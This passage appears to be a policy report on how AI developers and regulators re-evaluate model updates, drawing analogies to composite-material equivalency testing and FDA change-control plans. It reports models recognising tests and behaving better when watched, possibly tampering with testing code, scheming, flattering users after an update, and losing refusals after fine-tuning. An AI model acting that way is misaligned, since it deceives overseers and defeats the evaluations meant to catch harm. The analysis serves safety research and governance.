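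The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk has a related problem, because a fixed amount of compute can become a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. The Code's chairs wrote their chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or to consider measures of capability as well.

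### Changes agreed in advance

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some medical devices and software for screening job applicants. A system is a finished product that may contain a general-purpose model. The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether the system conforms to the Act before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification".

Article 3 of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, that company generally becomes the provider. Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The same change can therefore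 have different legal consequences depending on whether the provider planned for it.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let them avoid this for changes covered by an authorized predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

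- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against preset criteria and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. In a 2019 discussion paper that proposed an early version of the scheme, the FDA described hypothetical software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the retrained software meets the agreed criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another review. If the manufacturer also wants to claim that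 the software predicts instability 15 minutes in advance, the FDA must review the new claim.

The FDA approves the procedure before the update exists, whereas an equivalency program judges a material that already exists. The two are still similar, because the device manufacturer must test each update and may release it only if it passes. The main difference is that the device manufacturer judges the result itself, using criteria the FDA has already accepted, while the aircraft manufacturer or certifying agency decides after an equivalency test whether the new material is good enough.

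Section 515C also guards against gradual drift. A manufacturer can obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, but it must compare the new device with the older one as the FDA originally cleared or approved it, not with a version later changed under a plan. The EU Code leaves the corresponding question open for reference models.

Such plans suit software with a narrow task. The manufacturer of the intensive-care monitor can measure missed emergencies and false alarms, which cover most of what matters. No similarly short list of measures covers a chatbot, and its developer could not have written criteria for sycophancy or emergent misalignment before anyone thought of testing for them. A plan would be more realistic for limited updates, such as retraining a filter that detects requests about weapons or moving a model to new hardware.

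### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the same developer. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one, it must publish a transparency report with basic information such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

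SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must explain in a published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so two companies could make the same update and lawfully reach different conclusions. The framework must also explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities, a provision that METR (2025) cites in a revised version of its example framework.

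The law requires the large developers to publish their rules and follow them, and the state can seek penalties if they do not. But it sets no minimum test for a modified model and no standard for comparing it with its predecessor, so a developer could comply by publishing an honest report of a weak assessment.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

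## How AI developers decide which new versions get a full evaluation

The laws described above largely leave developers to judge whether an update is big enough to need a new assessment. The leading developers make this judgment under safety policies they write themselves. They report the results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. Early versions of the safety policies had numerical triggers, but developers had removed most of them by 2026.

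### From compute triggers to judgment

Anthropic used to tie full assessments to effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computation. If a developer triples both its computation and the efficiency of its methods, effective compute grows ninefold. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 rule required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

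A compute trigger prompts evaluations more often when progress is faster. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, it would take less than four. But this trigger is tied to gains in ability, so it would miss an update that takes little compute and weakens refusals, like Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning on ten harmful examples.

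The six-month limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) admits on the policy's web page that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the short interval led its teams to test often instead of testing well. That explanation is plausible, but the change also doubled the time improvements could accumulate without a full assessment.

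Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The July 2026 version instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones. The company does not publish a new Risk Report with each release.

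Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automated AI research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

A system card counts as a public analysis, so each release can become part of the baseline for the next. A series of small gains might therefore never trigger a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports are the main protection against this, much like the extra tests a prepreg supplier runs on every thirtieth batch.

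Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

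OpenAI also dropped a numerical trigger. Its first framework, in December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. This includes incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also includes significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if those changes make the earlier reports inapplicable.

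A developer has to test an update to find out whether its gains are unexpectedly large. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* therefore describes automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent updates, alongside "deep dives" by experts. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the automated evaluations cheap and the deep dives rigorous but less frequent. Reserving scarce experts for the deep dives is sensible, provided the automated tests cover whatever the update changed. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions.

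Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version required a risk assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model needed another assessment if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

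| Developer and policy date | What triggers more analysis | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; a "significantly more capable" public model; significantly greater risk from an internal model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level without adequate safeguards; significant changes in deployment | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
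| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A new frontier model; meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Internal safety and governance councils |

All three policies concentrate on catastrophic risks. They might not cover an update that causes a model to flatter its users, as one from OpenAI did in April 2025, even if the update changes the model's behavior substantially.

### What incremental releases tested and inherited

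Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, shows how the old trigger worked. According to Anthropic's system card addendum, the model had not reached either limit since the full assessment of its predecessor, Opus 4, so the policy required no further testing. Anthropic still ran mostly automated safety and capability tests and kept the stricter safeguards it had adopted for Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at that time allowed the release of a model that might have dangerous capabilities, as long as the required safeguards were in place.

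By 2026, Anthropic was comparing new models with more capable ones as well as with their direct predecessors. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. When discussing risk, it states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This comparison resembles the EU Code's comparison with a safe reference model. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 directly and found no new concerning alignment properties.

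The choice of baseline can change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A rule against any increase over the direct predecessor would have rejected Sonnet 5, while a limit on absolute risk would have accepted it. A more capable model that has proved safe is a reasonable baseline for dangerous abilities, but customers replacing Sonnet 4.6 also need to know how the new model's behavior differs from that of the one they use.

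An assessment borrowed from another model can also turn out to be too favorable. In September 2026, two months after the release of Opus 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Fable 5.1 "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The same uncertainty presumably applied to the original assessment of Fable 5, and so to the comparison with Opus 5. An aircraft company would have a similar problem if it found an error in its qualification data after several fabricators had passed equivalency tests against those data.

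Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how the case for a new model can rest partly on older ones. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe, undetected misalignment unlikely. Two other claims concern how Anthropic trained the new models and the results of testing them. The report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Experience with earlier models would then be a poor guide, and Anthropic would have to rely mainly on the tests.

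Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the November release an upgrade. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users in biology and cybersecurity. In testing, the new version formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, so an update that changes only the second digit of the version number is not necessarily small.

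Anthropic tested the new version widely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card covers biology, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and alignment, and includes testing by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. He labels the section on alignment risk a "delta", meaning it updates an existing assessment. Anthropic therefore seems to have saved more effort on the written argument than on the tests.

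OpenAI often publishes addenda to earlier system cards. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper and faster model. The tests include refusals, jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations and deception of users. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* compares the model mainly with GPT-5.6 Terra and calls it "a significant step up". A release can therefore be a major improvement over the product it replaces and still be documented as a supplement to a larger model's safety documents.

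The pace of these updates leaves little time for testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update on October 7, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another for Luna on October 29, 16 working days later. Under the EU Code, at least 20 working days are appropriate for most evaluations of a model's systemic risks. OpenAI could have tested the two updates in parallel, and smaller updates may not need full evaluations, but the schedule helps explain why developers want automated tests and reusable assessments.

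Developers sometimes let one test cover several versions of a product. The website 4o4-ai quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which treats most results for the standard model as applying to the Pro version, although Pro uses more computation in parallel. OpenAI tests Pro separately when that setting "could materially impact" the risks or the safeguards it needs. The extra computation is a change in the serving stack, and OpenAI's decision about which tests to repeat depends on correctly predicting what that change would affect.

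A model built for a new purpose may need deeper tests in one area. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, including troubleshooting virology experiments and predicting how a coronavirus enters cells. It also lists assessments of cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Testing the intended specialty most heavily is reasonable, but the research on emergent misalignment is a reason to keep some tests of unrelated behavior.

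| Release | Main new testing | Link to an earlier assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Mostly automated tests | Stayed below the trigger set after Opus 4's full assessment; kept its safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Risk and alignment tests | Compared with the more capable Fable 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Refusals, jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment | Addendum to GPT-6 Astra's card |
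| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Broad safety tests, some by outsiders | Updated the existing alignment-risk assessment |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Dangerous capabilities in all three of OpenAI's categories, and outside tests | New system card |

### The refusals that GPT-6.2 Astra lost

GPT-6.2 Astra got a fuller assessment than its version number might suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the three areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol the same ratings in the first two areas but rated only Astra "High" for self-improvement. A single rating for both models would have hidden this difference.

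Outside testers then found a problem in an early version. SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological threats, describes its tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters, called classifiers, around it. SecureBio tested versions with and without the filters.

With the filters off, earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, but the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them. SecureBio received access on October 26, reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and received new versions on November 6. An updated version without the filters refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

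Every version with the full production safeguards consistently refused these requests, so comparing the finished products would have shown no change. But one of the two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, had nearly stopped working for this kind of request, so a user who got past the filters would have met little resistance. Developers who compare only complete systems can miss such a loss, and they may later weaken or replace the filters without knowing how much depends on them.

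SecureBio could recognize the loss because it had results from earlier models in a similar configuration. This case is evidence against exempting new versions from outside evaluation too readily under the EU Code. OpenAI corrected the fault after learning which requests had revealed it, so passing the same test is weak evidence of a broader repair, as it was with Anthropic's blackmail dilemmas.

### What outsiders can check, and what they criticize

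For a composite, an outsider can look up NCAMP's qualification data and calculate the limits that a new sample must meet. System cards give outsiders some baseline data, because developers often print the scores of earlier models beside those of the new one. The cards give less information about what changed. Mowshowitz found that the description of training in the Fable 5.2 card did not differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards, so readers could not use it to decide which behavior to retest.

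Anthropic's policy allows it to redact training details to protect trade secrets. Unlike a prepreg supplier's customers, an AI company's customers usually have no right to review the recipe or approve important changes. Anthropic does share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

Acceptance limits are the hardest part to check. Mowshowitz complains that judgments about small increases in risk are "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. His example is a test in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours to plan difficult biology and chemistry projects. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

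Anthropic decided that the result did not cross its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, partly because no team had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but asked what score would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, readers cannot tell whether 15 days was close to the threshold or whether the next model could reach 25 days and still pass.

Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a different threshold, this one numerical, for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause. Days before the Fable 5.2 release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless treated the threshold as not crossed in the system card.

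If METR's factor is comparable with the rate in Anthropic's definition, an estimate of 1.9 that might be as high as 3 cannot show that the true figure is below 2. The conclusion then depends on who has the burden of proof, as in the choice between a standard equivalency test and a margin test. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and that case would have been hard to make from this evidence. When Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026, it acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define in measurable terms. Even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if the overall rate stayed constant or slowed.

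Critics also object to the policy's flexibility. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that flexibility is the policy's fundamental design principle and that the February rewrite broke promises people had relied on. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, replies that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic argues that its best tests change too often to specify far in advance, but acknowledges that developers may then have very different ideas of what a good assessment is.

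Anthropic's argument is stronger for the choice of tests than for the limits. A company could choose its tests shortly before each release and still write down, before running them, which results would stop the release. That would show that nobody had moved the limits after seeing the scores, though not whether the limits were sensible.

Outside review could partly make up for missing limits. Anthropic requires it when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers see nearly everything, cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

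### Models that customers fine-tune

Customers can create far more versions of a model than a developer could describe in system cards. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it relied on its moderation software and a GPT-4-based filter to screen customers' training data. Screening can catch openly harmful examples but offers little protection against data like Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions that weakened models' refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

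By 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation also described testing the finished model after each fine-tuning job. OpenAI checked the model's behavior in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit activity, each with a pass threshold set in advance. If too many answers in one category failed, OpenAI blocked the model and told the customer which category was responsible.

This test is closer to a composites acceptance test than anything in the developers' policies for their own updates, because it applies a fixed limit to every new version, whatever its maker intended. Its weakness is that it looks for known kinds of harmful content. Betley and colleagues produced their broadly misaligned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the controls in place at the time did not stop it. The developer has the customer's training data, so it could automatically generate test prompts resembling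 that data, which might reveal such failures.

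## Fitting the composite scheme to AI, part by part

OpenAI's fixed limits for customers' fine-tuned models work much like a composites acceptance test, but no published proposal appears to apply composites equivalency to AI. Nobody in either field has reviewed the comparison made in this report.

The nearest published analogy comes from aviation software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) examines DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use in certification. The applicant can keep using a qualified tool if neither the tool nor its use has changed. If only the operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent. A change to the tool itself requires requalification, but an impact analysis identifies which earlier results still hold.

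Zietsman applies these rules to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its system prompt, but not to the system itself. Aviation software standards require engineers to trace every piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do with a model's weights. This does not count against composites as a precedent, because composites engineers never had that kind of traceability. They test materials statistically because they can't reliably predict a material's strength from its ingredients.

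### The working parts of the scheme

| Part of the composites scheme | Nearest counterpart in AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | Exact copy of the weights, with a record of training and serving | Good for copies, poor for retraining |
| Baseline with measured scatter | Repeated tests of the old version; repeated training runs | Good for replies, rarely available for training runs |
| Properties that reveal a changed process | Token probabilities, refusals, internal features | Partial |
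| Change classes backed by experience | Developers' own judgment | Poor |
| Higher-level tests for larger changes | Long tasks with tools, then a limited release | Fair |
| Independent witnesses | Outside evaluators | Fair for major releases, poor for routine updates |

A developer can copy the finished product exactly, which no prepreg supplier can do. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, changes if even one weight does, so anyone with the file can check that it is the version the developer tested. But the hash doesn't cover the serving stack, and customers of a closed model cannot see the file. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the service. Ordinary randomness in the model's replies could also explain one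 failure in a small manual trial, and a customer cannot easily tell which was the cause.

Scatter between the baseline's replies is easy to measure, since the developer can run the old version as often as it likes. Scatter between training runs is much harder to measure because most developers have only one full run. Differences between successive releases are not a substitute. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of four open model lines on truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 points expected by chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between two successive generations.

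These were small models, and four of the five benchmarks were nonstandard versions. The generations also differed in training data and sometimes in size, so in composites terms they were new materials that kept an old name. The results are still a good reason not to carry a safety score from one release to the next without testing.

Composites engineers know which properties are likely to reveal a particular process fault. If they suspect pores, for example, they test shear between plies. AI developers know less about which tests will reveal a problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases and found that attacks using images as well as text succeeded 18% more often against the newer GPT models, while text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often. A developer that repeated only the text tests would have concluded that safety had improved.

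There is also no reliable shortcut for finding the questions that an update will affect. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several measures of how much a model had changed. On one set of programming problems, a measure that worked fairly well for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 was hardly better than guessing for the update to Qwen3.

Change classification is the part of the scheme that fits AI worst. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, proposes an impact analysis for every change that affects safety. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to the robot's body, its physical authority or its core behavior may need a new evaluation. This resembles the FAA's levels but lacks their worked examples and numerical boundaries. *Recursive Governance* (2026) avoids the problem by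 treating every new model version as a major change. The operator suspends the AI agent, discards the old baseline and validates the agent again. This is safer than guessing whether a change is minor, but it loses the entire saving from testing minor changes less.

Developers could build up the missing experience by recording what changed in each update and how risky they expected it to be, then running the full set of tests anyway. If 100 updates labeled minor all passed, the true failure rate for such updates could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 300 passes, that limit falls to about 1%. A large developer might collect that many within a few years, and several could do it sooner by sharing records, as aircraft companies share material data.

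For larger changes, testing the model on long tasks with real tools corresponds to testing a stiffened panel or a whole component. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, recommends fixed sets of normal and stressful cases, followed by a shadow or canary deployment. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives real inputs but is not allowed to act on them, while in a canary deployment it serves a small share of the traffic. Both can reveal faults that short prompts miss, but neither has an equivalent of the design load, the known force that an aircraft component must withstand.

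Independent witnesses review some major releases, but the work is slow. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could not wait three months for each review. Outsiders could instead approve the test procedure once and then check a sample of updates, much as the FAA oversees NCAMP's procedures without following every program.

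Unlike composites inspectors, AI witnesses also have to consider that a model might tamper with the test. Barrett and colleagues point out that the testing software is itself code, which a model working inside the company might be able to alter.

AI developers can give the old and new versions of a model the same test and can usually return the old version to service if the new one fails. They can also run the old version on prompts written years later, whereas a composites engineer must rely on recorded results from coupons broken in tests long ago.

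### Four objections

*Small changes can have wide effects.* Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model, may each pass their tests but behave differently when merged. It also notes that a reworded prompt may still trigger an unwanted behavior that a patch was meant to remove.

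The best reply is to keep testing every area, but with fewer prompts in each. After a legal fine-tune, for example, the developer would still test medicine, code and refusals. If an update causes misbehavior on 6% of prompts in some area, 100 prompts have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one example. If the rate is 0.4%, the chance is only 33%. A broad, shallow program can therefore catch frequent failures with few prompts but will often miss rare ones, so it should also include prompts that resemble the new training data, where hidden failures are more likely.

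*Models may recognize a test.* A model may behave better when a prompt looks like an evaluation, whereas a coupon breaks at the same load whether or not anyone is measuring it. Barrett and colleagues argue that a model that becomes stealthy enough will defeat tests for stealth, and that Google DeepMind did not show that this point was still in the future. They also note that a model that doesn't act as if it knows its situation may lack that knowledge or may have chosen not to use it.

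Comparing two versions' test scores helps only if both versions recognize tests equally often. Suppose the old version misbehaves 2% of the time, both in tests and in use. The new version misbehaves 4% of the time in use, but it recognizes half of the test prompts and behaves perfectly on those. Both versions score 2% in tests, although the update has doubled the rate of misbehavior in use.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by drawing prompts from real use and running shadow deployments. They can also look for changes in internal features linked to misbehavior. These measures reduce the problem but do not remove it, particularly for a model that is trying to deceive its testers. Barrett and colleagues add that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Even if no model recognized a test,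 demonstrating such a low probability by testing alone would take about 3 billion independent trials without a failure. For the worst harms, a reduced testing program can therefore support an argument that rests mainly on other safeguards, but cannot replace that argument.

*The intended use is open-ended.* An aircraft designer knows which loads and temperatures a wing must withstand, whereas people ask a chatbot about almost anything. But a prepreg supplier doesn't know every future use of its material either. The shared database covers basic properties, and each aircraft company adds the tests its own design needs. Similarly, an AI developer could test general behavior, and a hospital or bank could test its own application. This would work well for models that businesses build into products, but less well for a public chatbot, because there is no second company to test the application.

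*Updates are usually meant to improve a model.* An equivalency test, however, checks for sameness. This objection is easier to meet, because the composites strength test already lets a stronger material pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) defines an acceptable update as one that is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than an agreed margin on all the others.

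The claimed improvement also needs checking. Sunaryono found that many small apparent gains were false. When the observed gain was above 2 points, at most 4% of accepted updates were false improvements, and above 5 points there were none among 726. The models tested were small classifiers, so the exact thresholds may not apply to language models.

The FAA treats a much stronger fiber as a new material with its own design values. An AI update that makes a model substantially more capable should likewise get a full evaluation instead of the reduced program, since a more capable model may also be more dangerous.

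### Losses that add up

Suppose an assistant correctly declines 95% of harmful requests, and the developer lets each update be up to 1 percentage point worse than the previous version. Ten updates at that limit would bring the rate down to 85%. If the developer instead compares every update with the original, the rate cannot fall below 94%, barring test errors.

More precise tests do not prevent gradual decline if each update is compared only with the version before it. Suppose each update loses half a point and the test has a standard error of 0.1 points. Each update is then almost certain to pass a 1-point non-inferiority test, and ten updates lose 5 points in total. If updates are compared with the original version instead, the first still passes, but the second has lost a full point in total and has only a 5% chance of passing.

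Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four treatments, each tested against the one before, that end up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials against a placebo.

According to the same literature, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment during a trial, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Safety filters can have a similar effect in AI tests. If the same filters block harmful replies from both versions, the results will look alike even when one model has nearly stopped refusing. SecureBio's tests of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra revealed this loss of refusals, for requests about evading biosecurity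 screening, only when the filters were off.

Feng and colleagues simulated bio-creep in a medical classifier. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of 5 points for each. Every proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but after ten of them both measures would be 6.25 points lower. Comparing each proposal with every approved version prevented this decline, which a comparison with only the last approved version allowed.

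Comparing updates only with the original, however, does not protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. The rule that compared updates only with the original performed worst because it let the classifier lose nearly all its gains. The rule that used only the latest version gave the best average performance here because its tests were less strict and approved good updates sooner. A developer could combine the two approaches by using the original as the minimum standard and raising that standard whenever a new version proves clearly better.

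A fixed baseline also needs current test data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for controlling accumulated errors work only if the data stay the same. Chatbot users change their requests, and attackers invent new ones. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of prompts and a fresh set. The original model can be run on the fresh prompts too, but the comparison becomes less precise as later versions differ more from the original, so later updates will need larger tests.

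*RADE* also suggests counting how often two versions give different kinds of response, such as when one answers and the other declines. This count misses cases in which both versions answer but the new version's answer is more dangerous.

### Keeping a safety case valid

Passing the comparison provides one piece of evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give a typical argument for an update. Two earlier versions have run safely for over a year, and the new version equals or beats them on safety benchmarks, so it is probably safe too. They warn that this kind of argument depends on how well the tests represent real conditions and weakens as the systems diverge.

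Lee and colleagues want to link each claim in a safety case to current measurements, so that a change in the results prompts a review. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes software for doing this. The software stores each safety claim as a machine-readable record with the measured value, test method, conditions and a hash of the exact model. Rules then determine what happens to a claim after a change. For example, a claim that a dataset contains no personal information does not carry over unchanged to a model trained on it. The developer must instead measure how well the model resists attempts to find out what was in its training data.

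The hash is the most dependable part of Zhao's system because it prevents anyone from quietly attaching an old result to a new model. The rules for carrying claims forward are less certain. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score. This may not be cautious enough, because a combination isn't guaranteed to be as safe as its weakest member.

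*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI safety cases that start only when a finished model is ready for release. It argues that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not simply because they pass their tests. This supports keeping a process record for every AI update, since knowing how the training data was chosen and filtered gives a developer evidence that test scores cannot provide.

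Barrett and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's safety case included little detail on when it would stop being valid. It covered "immediate successors" within four months but did not tie this limit to measurable criteria. The company was presumably working to improve planning and other useful abilities that could also help a model scheme. It was also unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research, which would need less precision.

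The reviewers recommend that a safety case state three things:

- the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or news of a threat
- how the developer will collect evidence from use, including near misses, and feed it back into the risk assessment
- the model versions, uses and capability levels to which the argument applies

They stress that without change control and regression tests, evidence for one version guarantees nothing about a slightly different one. Their example is from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The established product was not at fault, and few people would have ranked such an update as a major change.

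*Towards Safe World Models* describes the practical task as working out which certificates, limits and test cases a change has invalidated. This could save a lot of work, but only if the developer understands how the change affects the system. That is often realistic for a new filter but usually not for fine-tuned weights, because one set of weights produces all of the model's behavior.

The scheme would be harder to apply to models that learn during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Many users who push back against a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the assistant,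 even though no one decided to release an update. According to the article, this kind of learning is still far off for the leading models.

One of the article's proposals is to limit how far the model may drift before a new evaluation. The fine-tuning experiments showed that distance alone is a poor measure of danger. A simpler rule would be a time limit like the one for prepreg, which a fabricator may use only for a set number of days outside the freezer because its resin keeps reacting. A developer could similarly let a model learn for a fixed period, then freeze a copy and test it as an update. Testing a copy would also stop the live model from learning to pass the tests, another danger the article raises.

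### Three updates under one scheme

Suppose a developer has fully evaluated an assistant and keeps the weights, serving settings and results as a baseline. Before each update, the developer describes the change, sets the margins and assigns a provisional class. A failed test moves the update to a higher class.

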